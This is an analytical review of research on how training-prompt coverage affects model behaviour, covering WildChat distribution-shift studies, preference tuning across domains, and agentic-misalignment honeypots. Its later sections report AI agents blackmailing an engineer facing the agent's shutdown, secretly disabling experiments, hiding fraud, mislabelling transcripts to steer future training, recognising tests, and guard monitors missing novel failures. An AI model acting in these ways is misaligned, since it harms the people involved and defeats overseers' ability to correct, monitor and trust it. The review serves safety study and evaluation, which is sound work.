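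The training method could instead explain much of the difference between these results. The successes with one or two prompts all come from reinforcement learning, while the experiments in which variety helped mostly use supervised fine-tuning. However, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning on small, carefully selected sets also gave good results. The extra prompts in the RLHF experiment failed for lack of reliable feedback, so that experiment doesn't help settle the question.

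None of the mathematics tests measured whether the model applied what it had learned only where appropriate. Every question had one right answer, so working step by step and boxing the result was always suitable. A model trained on the sail problem might do the same when asked for a condolence letter. To separate the two explanations, researchers could take a behaviour a model can already perform, such as asking for a missing detail, and train it with each method on one prompt, on 16 and on several thousand. They would then need to test the model on requests where asking is helpful and on others where it is only a nuisance, like Gopher's question about 6 + 2.

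## Models trained on one group's prompts and tested on another's

In most of the experiments above, researchers decided how the training and test prompts would differ. Once a model is in use, unplanned differences arise as new people bring new tasks. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tried to measure how much these differences reduce performance. Their study, called LENS, reports a "73% average loss" when models trained on some users' prompts are tested on other prompts. The figure is easy to misread and parts of the result are hard to believe, so it is weaker evidence for matching training prompts to deployment than it first appears.

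### The LENS comparison

Seegmiller and Preum took the first prompt and first reply from about 479,000 English conversations in WildChat. They divided these in three ways.

| Division | Groups | Training sets | Prompts in each | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 equal periods, in order of date | 10 | 10,000 | 64 |
| User group | When an internet address first appeared, and how many prompts it sent per day | 8 | 10,000 | 56 |
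| Location | Five American states, Paris, Tokyo, Moscow and Krasnodar Krai in Russia | 9 | 5,000 | 72 |

Each of the 192 settings pairs training prompts from one group with test prompts from another. The researchers fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion) on each of the 27 training sets, which gave 81 models. All 81 learned to imitate the replies that OpenAI's models had given in the log.

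The researchers then compared each model with an "oracle", which started from the same base model but was trained on prompts from the test group. For example, one model is trained on prompts from Tokyo, the oracle is trained on prompts from California, and both answer 100 new prompts from California. GPT-4o picked the better answer to each prompt or declared a tie. The comparison therefore measures how much a developer would gain by having data from the right group, not how good the answers are.

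### Measuring how far apart two sets of prompts are

LENS's main measure of similarity is MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in *MAUVE* (2021) to compare machine-written text with human text. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a program sorts the texts from both sets into clusters of similar ones. Two histograms, P and Q, then show the share of each set's texts in each cluster.

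The usual way to compare two histograms is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P|Q) = Σ P log(P / Q),

but it is infinite if P has texts in a cluster where Q has none. Pillutla and colleagues avoid this by comparing each set with a blend of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points

( e^(−c·KL(Q|R)), e^(−c·KL(P|R)) )

trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. Identical sets score 1, and very different sets score close to 0. The constant c controls how quickly the score falls.

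Two sets of prompts can be mostly alike and still have a MAUVE score of only 0.54, because the score is not the percentage of prompts they share. With c at 5, the score is about 0.54 if 18% of each set belongs to clusters the other lacks and the rest of the mix is the same. If that share is 60%, the score is about 0.05.

Averaged over the three base models, the results were:

| Division | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
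|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

### What the 73% refers to

The 73% is the average share of comparisons that a model lost to its oracle, not a fall in accuracy. A slightly worse answer counts as much as a useless one, so a model could lose every comparison while giving answers nearly as good as the oracle's, if GPT-4o detected the difference each time.

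The effect of time was milder than the average effect. The oracle won about 54% of the comparisons that had a winner. Models lost more often as the gap between their training data and the test period grew, so training on older prompts does seem to hurt performance, but only modestly over the log's thirteen months.

Some of that gap may come from the replies. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 handled 76% of WildChat's conversations and GPT-4 handled the rest, with GPT-4 handling the majority from January 2024. The oracle always had access to later data than the model it was compared with, so it often had better replies to imitate.

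The design may also understate the value of recent prompts. When the test prompts come from the eighth period, the oracle is trained on a random sample from all eight, so only about an eighth of its training prompts are from the test period. If the other model's data stop after the fourth period, half of the oracle's prompts come from periods that the other model's data also cover. In that setting, the smaller Qwen model lost 53% of its comparisons and won 30%. OpenAI found that old public chats still predict a current model's failure rates, which is consistent with prompts going out of date slowly.

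### Whether the larger losses are believable

The LENS results for user groups and locations are far more extreme. The oracle won almost every comparison that wasn't a tie, although it and the model it was compared with had the same base model and number of training examples, and both learned from ChatGPT's replies. By comparison, InstructGPT's supervised baseline beat the FLAN model only about 70% of the time, even though those two had learned from very different responses.

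Differences between the prompts don't account for this. By MAUVE and the study's three other measures, user groups differed less than time periods did, but models lost twice as often across groups as across time periods. On one of these measures, perplexity (how well a model fine-tuned on one set predicts the other), user groups differed no more than random samples did. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average across time periods, but the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's, compared with 44% across time periods.

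The contrast arises partly because the oracles for user groups and locations were trained only on prompts from the test group, while only a fraction of the time oracles' training prompts came from the test period.

The oracles may also have trained on other prompts from the people who wrote the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum kept the test prompts out of the oracle's training set, but they didn't split the data by user. They removed only exact duplicates, and it is unclear how many, since they give the same count of 479,000 before and after this step. A template with one word changed would count as a new prompt. *AI Fiction in the Wild* describes a WildChat user who revised the same story prompt, about a news editor called Meredith Lexington, in more than 30 conversations over hours and days. A random split would put most of such a user's prompts in the oracle's training set and some in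 the test set.

LENS's examples suggest that this happened. Two sample prompts from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story, and two from Pennsylvania ask for a script about college sports. These look like one person's habits in each state, not regional differences. The researchers read a small sample from the high-volume group by hand and found variations of one template several times. An example of change over time is a request to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) counted 145,547 conversations with what appears to be the same template in the extended version of WildChat.

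Other researchers have taken more care with the same log. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) removed near-duplicates, cutting the English conversations from 478,498 to 384,336, and then put each user's conversations entirely in either the training set or the test set. Suh and colleagues also split their data by user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) removed 5,777 accounts that seemed to be running scripts.

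An overlap in users is realistic for some developers, because a company's customers come back, often with the same templates. A model trained on last month's logs should handle their prompts better. For these developers, the oracle's advantage is a real benefit of using their own logs. But that advantage doesn't show how well the model would serve new customers, or that people in Pennsylvania need different answers from people in Massachusetts.

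Language is another problem with the location splits. Seegmiller and Preum relied on WildChat's labels to select English conversations, but their example from Paris is in French: "explique de manière claire pour ma documentation ma pipeline". *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* describes a second check that removes conversations containing any language other than English. Without such a check, the Paris oracle could train on any remaining French, while the training data for a Michigan model probably contained much less of it.

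Neither language nor repeated templates can explain most of the result, though. Loss rates varied so little between location settings (a standard deviation of 5 points) that the 20 settings pairing one American state with another must also have averaged at least 79%. The same calculation for user groups gives at least 79% when the test prompts came from people who sent few prompts per day, and the researchers found that these people rarely used templates.

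Differences in reply quality don't explain it either. Each user group and location supplied training prompts in some settings and test prompts in others. If one group had received better replies, models trained on its data should have beaten other groups' oracles, but this almost never happened.

That leaves much of the result unexplained, and an error in the training or judging is a real possibility. One way to check is to train two models on random samples of the same prompts and compare them. They should win about equally often, so if one lost 88% of the time, the procedure would be at fault. Seegmiller and Preum calculated MAUVE for 72 pairs of random samples but didn't report win or loss rates for them. Until someone runs this check and keeps users apart, the figures for user groups and locations are a poor basis for deciding whose prompts to collect.

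*FedLLM-Bench* (2024) found a much smaller gap when dividing WildChat data among separate "clients". On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, a general test scored out of 10, models trained on one client's data averaged 4.15, and a model trained across clients scored 4.81. This result isn't directly comparable with that of LENS, because the single-client models also had less data and the test questions weren't the clients' own. It still suggests that training on one group's prompts can teach a fair amount of general instruction following.

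### From small models to frontier models

In LENS, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did no better against its oracles than the 7-billion-parameter one. This is weak evidence about frontier models, because they differ from the LENS models in training as well as size. Each LENS model was a pretrained model that learned to be an assistant from 5,000 or 10,000 examples, all from one group or a limited period. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and did no reinforcement learning. A frontier developer trains on prompts from many kinds of users at once and uses several more stages of training.

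Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the problem matters most for small specialized models with their own users, such as customer-service models. The set-up is more realistic for such models, but even the developer of a customer-service model can usually mix data from several sources. LENS didn't test a training set drawn from all the groups. If 10,000 mixed prompts did nearly as well as each group's oracle, developers would have little need to predict who their users will be.

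### Preference tuning in a new domain

LENS covers only supervised fine-tuning. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested whether improvements from preference tuning carry over from one domain (the source) to another (the target). They trained models on the source and tested them on the target, using three pairs of domains: summaries of Reddit posts and of news articles, answers about engineering and about cooking, and harmful requests about cybercrime and about violence.

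They compared two families of methods. DPO, KTO and ORPO train the model directly on a fixed collection of judged responses. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that use a reward model. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano chose summaries written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 over summaries written by people. All the fine-tuning used Reddit data.

| Method | Reddit | News | Gap |
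|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| Then KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| Then ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| Then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| Then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods such as DPO specialize too much in the source domain, while GRPO avoids this. But DPO, PPO and GRPO did about equally well on news, each winning between 58% and 60% of comparisons. DPO's gap is large because it did so much better on Reddit. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, DPO gained 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, so almost three-quarters of its gain carried over. A developer who expected only news articles would have little reason to prefer any of the three, and one who expected both kinds of text would do best with DPO. The ranking of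 the gaps also depends on the model. With the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, DPO's gap was only 1 point, while GRPO's was 8.3.

Moving from engineering to cooking seemed to make little difference, partly because the judge missed problems of style. For example, one model trained on engineers' answers explained that vegetables go under a roasting turkey mainly to protect against smoke and oven fires. When the researchers told the judge to penalize answers in the wrong style for the subject, the win rates of models trained only on engineering fell by three to four points. GPT-4o may have missed similar problems in LENS, since it applied the same standard to every group. *TPO* (2026) distinguishes shifts in user groups, prompts and preferences, and proposes a version of DPO that accounts for all three.

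In the safety test, most methods that used only cybercrime data did little to make the models safer, even on cybercrime requests. GRPO raised Llama's share of safe responses from 38% to 44% on cybercrime and from 33% to 40% on violence. The gain carried over to violence, but the model still gave unsafe responses to most requests of both kinds.

The clearest evidence for matching training prompts to test prompts comes from a follow-up experiment on summaries. A larger "teacher" model wrote new summaries, and the researchers varied only whether these were of Reddit posts or news articles. Llama won 44.2% of comparisons on news after supervised fine-tuning on the Reddit summaries, and 83.4% after supervised fine-tuning on the news summaries. With DPO, the figures were 62.9% and 78.5%. A tenth of the news data was enough to reach 83.7% with supervised fine-tuning.

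This improvement made the model's writing more uniform. The researchers generated 16 summaries of each of 500 texts and measured how much their meanings varied, with 0 meaning no variation. The score was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning on the original Reddit data, but only 0.07 to 0.08 after DPO, KTO or ORPO on the teacher's news data. PPO and GRPO kept more variety, at 0.22 and 0.25. About 10% of the summaries from the model trained with DPO on the teacher's data followed a formula that began "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of human-written ones. Uniformity does little harm in news summaries, but it would be a serious fault in a model used to write stories.

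A simpler remedy was to include both domains in supervised fine-tuning, using the original summaries. Llama's win rate rose from 36.1% to 57.3% on news and from 59.6% to 61.6% on Reddit. When the researchers trained on the two domains one after the other, the win rate on news was 56.4% if Reddit came second but only 35.2% if news did, apparently because the second stage damaged the summarizing skill the model had learned from Reddit.

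## Whether good behaviour learnt in chat carries over to agent tasks

Prompts in deployment can differ from training prompts in form as well as in subject or sender. An agent's prompts list tools that the model can use, for example to send an email. Developers had some reason to hope that a model trained to refuse harmful requests in chat would also avoid doing harm when it had tools.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that good behaviour learnt in chat often failed to carry over to agent tasks. Its researchers tested models from many developers on honeypots, which are staged tasks that offer a tempting chance to do something wrong. In the best-known one, an agent that reads a company's email learns that a man at the company is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, reports that Claude Opus 4 did so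 in up to 96% of runs, and describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and what reduced the misbehaviour. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' harmlessness training had consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough while people mainly used models for chat.

### The same gap in other models

Other models also behave differently once they have tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found in *Mind the GAP* that six leading models sometimes refused a request in words while making the forbidden tool call. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models committed substantially more violations when they had tools, even on prompts they had refused when limited to text.

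In another Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then begun to misbehave more widely. After safety training on chat-style prompts, the models behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agent tasks.

An agent can also do harm when nobody asks for anything harmful. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested 19 open models on 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate requests. In one, a user whose disk is almost full asks the agent to delete as many files as possible. A careful agent would first find out which files matter, but all 19 models typically acted at the first opportunity. Chat safety training mostly teaches a model when to refuse, and refusing wouldn't help the user with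 the full disk.

Plaut then trained four of these models for safety on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. Their safety improved greatly, and 84% of the gain remained after a later round of training for helpfulness. But the safer models were less helpful, and training for both aims at once didn't remove the trade-off. The experiment shows that training on agent tasks works, but because the training and test tasks came from the same collection, it doesn't show how far the benefit extends to tasks from outside it.

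### Why Claude 4 misbehaved

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the behaviour. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, or the model might have learnt it while training for other skills, such as coding. The third possibility was that the safety training did not carry over to unfamiliar agent tasks, so the model fell back on habits from pretraining. The web contains many stories about AIs that turn on people, and the honeypots resemble the openings of those stories.

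They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a honeypot about cancer research when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have shaped how the model played the character called Claude more than how it expected AIs in general to behave. But the model misbehaved quite often even under its own name.

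The researchers also tried to directly change the habits the model learnt in pretraining. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of them aimed at blackmail or the other tests, and then gave it ordinary chat fine-tuning. It misbehaved significantly less than a model not trained on the stories. Training on a larger collection, which added documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave), cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of this text contained prompts for the model to answer, so more varied prompts are not the only way to fill a gap in prompt coverage.

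Both results are weaker evidence about what caused the misbehaviour than about how to fix it, because a model that had learned to blackmail from faulty rewards might also improve after reading stories about honest AIs. A more direct test of the cause was to run reinforcement learning on a smaller model. If the rewards had encouraged misbehaviour, it should have become more common, but it became less common, even in a model that had not received the special documents.

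That test counts against the first explanation but provides little evidence about the second, because the researchers used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness and didn't report a similar run on coding or other skills. MacDiarmid and colleagues show that training for such skills can cause wider misbehaviour. A gap in coverage still looks like the best explanation for Claude 4's behaviour, but the evidence doesn't rule out a contribution from the rest of its training.

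### Training on near-copies of the test

Adding the missing kind of prompt to the training data reduced misbehaviour only modestly. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots, in which an AI with a strong goal discovers an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to 15%.

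This is a surprisingly small change, since every training example showed the right behaviour in almost the same situation as the test. Changing the responses helped more. The researchers generated new ones with extra instructions in the system prompt, for example to respect established rules and be open about uncertainty, and deleted those instructions before training. In these responses the model still declined the bait, but it more often explained why taking it would be wrong. Training on them cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and using almost three times as much data of the same kind cut it to about 1%.

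The reasons given in the responses may have helped by ruling out some unintended rules that also fit the training data. A transcript in which the model just does its task fits both "don't use private information to threaten people" and "ignore anything in the inbox that isn't part of the task". A response that discusses the harm to the person fits only the first rule.

### Advice on users' dilemmas

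The researchers then wrote prompts that looked much less like the test. In these, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. One user runs security for a regional power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, because an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. Attackers now move faster than staff can approve defences, and the user asks how far to raise the 10% limit. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what went wrong in the earlier incident, and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing people from the decision.

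Three million tokens of such conversations worked as well as the best near-copies. Kutasov and colleagues call this a 28-fold reduction in data, so they were comparing it with the larger set of 85 million tokens. They also left out steps in preparing the advice data to find out which ones mattered.

| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
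| Near-copies of the test, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, responses with ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, responses with ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the prompts | about 3 million | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the responses | about 3 million | 19% |

In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each prompt to make it more realistic and to remove common patterns, such as users who introduce themselves by name. Leaving out this step made a difference of 2%, which is within the margin of error. Claude also rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, nearly all the benefit disappeared.

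More natural and varied wording in the prompts therefore doesn't explain why the advice data worked. The variety of topics may still have mattered, but the experiment didn't test this because every version started from the same broad set of principles and situations. A developer could test it by training one model on a hundred versions of the power-grid question and another on a hundred different dilemmas, with equally good responses in both sets.

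The experiment also doesn't show that advice prompts are better in themselves than near-copies. Before the final rewriting, the advice responses came from a similar procedure to the better near-copy responses, with extra instructions in the system prompt. At that point the advice data left misbehaviour at 19%, while the near-copies had cut it to 3%. The near-copy set was ten times as large, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but much of the advice data's advantage probably comes from its answers rather than its prompts.

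A model can give good advice and then act against it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, asked small open models what a person in a given situation should do, and separately asked them to act as that person, with the same list of options. In one scenario, an administrator can protect three jobs by understating a hospital's waiting times. OLMo-3 recommended reporting the honest figure, but entered the false one in 20 of 32 attempts. Its actions contradicted its advice in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed the study's screening.

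Fine-tuning seems to determine whether a model has this fault. Meta's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 showed it, but Tülu 3, which another developer trained from the same pretrained model, did not. When the researcher had the two models with the fault think about the stakes before choosing, their actions moved closer to their judgments. This fits Anthropic's finding that reasons help. But the extra thinking also made OLMo-3 more likely to follow a written rule when doing so would harm somebody else, so reasoning is not a dependable safeguard.

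### Unused tools and varied system prompts

Anthropic's most direct test of prompt variety used reinforcement learning. The basic training tasks covered many topics, but most had a harmful request or attempted jailbreak in the user's message and a short system prompt or none. The researchers added tool definitions to some of these tasks and replaced the system prompts with more varied and complex ones, some describing situations where helping might seem acceptable. They left the user messages unchanged. The model never needed the tools, and a user was always present, so the new tasks were still chats and not very similar to the honeypots.

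Mixing in the altered tasks made the model improve faster on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues say in their introduction that this training "substantially reduced" misbehaviour, but in their results they call the improvement "small but significant". The second description is safer to rely on because it accompanies the comparison itself and concerns the speed of improvement. They give no percentages for either description.

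The effect probably occurs because a model can no longer satisfy its training by refusing harmful requests only when there are no tools. The result also suggests that a variety of tools can help even when the model doesn't have to use them, unlike in DIVE, where agents practised with hundreds of working tools. But the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together. A system prompt that makes a harmful request sound legitimate makes the training harder as well as more varied, and the added difficulty alone might have produced the improvement.

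The experiment is encouraging for developers mainly because the change takes little work. They can attach tool definitions to existing chat prompts without collecting new messages from users.

### What near-zero scores can hide

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. Training their experimental models on near-copies also improved the honeypot scores but not the results of a broader automated audit, in which the model trained on advice did best.

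A test is normally used to estimate how a model will behave in many untested situations. Once a developer trains the model on close copies of the test, the score mostly measures how well the model handles those copies. Much of the underlying problem may remain, but the developer can no longer rely on the test to detect it.

An independent comparison supports this account. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote 35 new scenarios set in seven industries and ran each model 875 times. To make the scenarios less obvious as tests, they let the agent discover the threat to its goals and the chance to misbehave while doing routine work. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 7.0% of runs and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, in 0.2%. Anthropic changed its safety training between the two models, but it also changed other things, so the difference can't be attributed to the training prompts alone. Even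 Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much less often than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so in 62.1% of runs.

A model may also score well because it recognises the test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model's internal representations of ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. In a later study, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers suppressed internal signs of test awareness, and the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. This is far below the rates of some earlier models, so recognising the test probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. But the suppression may not have removed all of the model's awareness, and interfering with a model's internals can change its behaviour in other ways.

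Anthropic has said that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. It chose not to publish full results from these honeypots for Haiku 4.5 itself, because it didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real emergencies. According to its explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model's output often stated that it was in a test, and all the scenarios were variants of three basic ones.

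For Opus 4.5, Anthropic stopped training on honeypot-like prompts and used users' dilemmas instead. An early version of the model mentioned being tested less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but the final version mentioned it about as often. Anthropic suspects that training the model to think about the motives behind users' prompts had also taught it to suspect tests. Suppressing the model's internal signs of knowing it was being tested had less effect than in Sonnet 4.5. Results on two of the honeypots didn't change, and blackmail increased slightly. Removing the honeypot-like prompts may therefore have made the scores more trustworthy, even though the model still noticed tests.

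The original scenarios are now much less useful for testing other developers' models too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small replication of the blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios with four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. None took the harmful action in any of 48 runs. The researchers believe developers now train on these published scenarios, and they call for harder and less public ones.

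### Failures in new situations

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) went looking for failures that the old honeypots would miss. They placed newer models in simulated jobs and found four kinds:

- An agent at an AI company secretly disabled an experiment that it objected to.
- An agent working for the founder of a failing company helped to hide a suspicious payment from investors.
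- A model that was grading transcripts gave false labels to influence how future models would behave.
- An agent that could not report a safety problem outside its company coached a hesitant employee to do so.

The results varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while the five Claude models in that comparison never did so in 100 runs. But some Claude models interfered openly without permission, including Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs. In the fraud scenario, DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in every run, Opus 4.6 in 8 of 20, Opus 4.5 in two and Sonnet 4.6 in none.

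These figures don't estimate how often models misbehave in real use, because the researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them while testing particular models. A low score may only mean that they didn't find a version that would have made that model fail. They also didn't run the scenarios on Claude models from before Anthropic changed its safety training, so their results can't show whether the change reduced these failures. Some failures did remain after it, since Anthropic had applied its newer methods to every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards.

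A gap between chat and agent tasks does not easily explain the false labels, because the main experiment used a single prompt and no tools. The model had to label whether another AI had followed its instructions. In each transcript the AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases when told that future models would learn to avoid behaviour labelled "non-compliant", and in 16.7% when told that they would learn to avoid behaviour labelled "compliant".

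The safety training may have included too few examples of grading, in which case more grading prompts would help. Training the model to reason about ethics may also have made it more likely to put its own view of a good outcome ahead of an accurate answer. Fixing that would require different training responses, ones that show the model openly declining to give a label. Nobody has tested these explanations. Stricter instructions about what counted as compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model then usually declined to label the transcript.

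### More varied data for detecting failures

Developers also train separate classifiers, called guard models, to read conversations and flag unsafe behaviour. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether varied training data helps such a classifier recognise new kinds of failure. The basic classifier caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training set, but an average of 31.3% across seven kinds of failure it had not seen. It caught 0.6% of cases in which an assistant covered up a missing or failed tool, and no cases of insecure code.

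Adding one new kind of failure to the training data sometimes helped a classifier catch another kind, but often because the two were similar. To separate the effect of variety, the researchers left out each kind of failure in turn and trained one classifier on the other six together. They compared it with six classifiers that each had only one of those kinds added, counting a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. The classifier trained on all six kinds did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, and about as well on most other kinds.

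This comparison probably understates the value of variety. The researchers set every classifier to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so the group of six could raise up to six times as many false alarms as the single classifier, yet it did no better on most kinds of failure. However, some kinds remained hard to catch after training on all the others, and a classifier's success at recognising bad behaviour is only indirect evidence of how an agent would behave.

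Feng and colleagues also added a detector for conversations that look unlike the training data. One detector raised the average across the seven unseen kinds to 38.1%, but the combined system flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. After the researchers gave the detector 20 harmless Swahili examples, false alarms fell to 7.6%. A few examples can fix an error like this once developers know which kind of conversation is missing.

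## Predicting behaviour in deployment by replaying conversations

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it on prompts that users sent to an earlier one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes OpenAI's version of this method, called Deployment Simulation. The researchers compared forecasts of a model's behaviour based on recent private conversations with forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts and on old public chats. This comparison measures how well each sample of prompts represents the ones users will send next. It can't show which prompts make a model better, because the replayed prompts are used for testing, not for training.

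### How a replay works

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, after software has removed identifying information. They delete everything after the chosen message and use the rest of the conversation as a prompt. For example, a prompt might contain a user's question about train fares to Bristol, GPT-5.2's answer, and the user's next question about the price of four tickets with a railcard.

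GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates the real product. The researchers simulate only one reply, because in early trials longer simulations didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

An automated audit then searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. For each known kind, a grader (another OpenAI model with fixed instructions) checks each reply for it, and the share it flags is the forecast. If it flags 24 replies out of 200,000, the forecast is 12 per 100,000. OpenAI can publish this figure before release in a system card, its safety report on a new model. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the resulting rate with the forecast.

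Because the prompts are a random sample, the forecast needs no importance weights, as long as people use the new model the way they used the old one.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the others involve dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

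OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2. The median error was 1.5. Forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but any method that roughly identified the common categories would produce a high correlation, because some categories are nearly a hundred times as common as others.

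### Representative prompts against difficult ones

OpenAI's system cards already reported results on "Challenging Prompts", taken from real conversations where earlier models had answered badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on them don't represent average traffic. For example, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of these prompts about hate, while the grader flagged hate in 0.039% of its replies in real use.

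Difficult prompts might still show whether a problem is getting better or worse. To test this, Williams and colleagues pooled nine categories of harmful content across three releases, giving 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13, while difficult prompts did so in 7. Across all 27 cases, replays were right 20 times and difficult prompts 16 times.

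Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in the extremism category. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change, while the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Without extremism, the replays score 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10, a much smaller gap.

However, the extremism result shows that, like the honeypots, tests built from known failures stop being informative once a developer has fixed those failures. GPT-5.4 also had a perfect score on the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, but in real use the grader flagged it for helping with such crimes 11.4 times per 100,000 replies.

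The researchers also forecast GPT-5.4's rates from the difficult-prompt scores, using the relationship between scores and real rates for the three earlier models. Forecasts from replays were closer to the real rates in six of nine categories. Difficult prompts are better for checking whether known failures have returned, and for testing dangerous situations that a random sample would probably miss.

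### No overall gain over the previous model's rates

A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replays were more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was no better. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
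|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replays correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which no one could have predicted from the old rate. They also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common.

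Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replays predicted the rate better than the simple forecast of no change in 8 of these, but in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but nobody knows beforehand which rates will change. Choosing categories this way also puts the simple forecast at a disadvantage, because it is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one of them. The results support using replays to warn of large changes more than to estimate exact rates.

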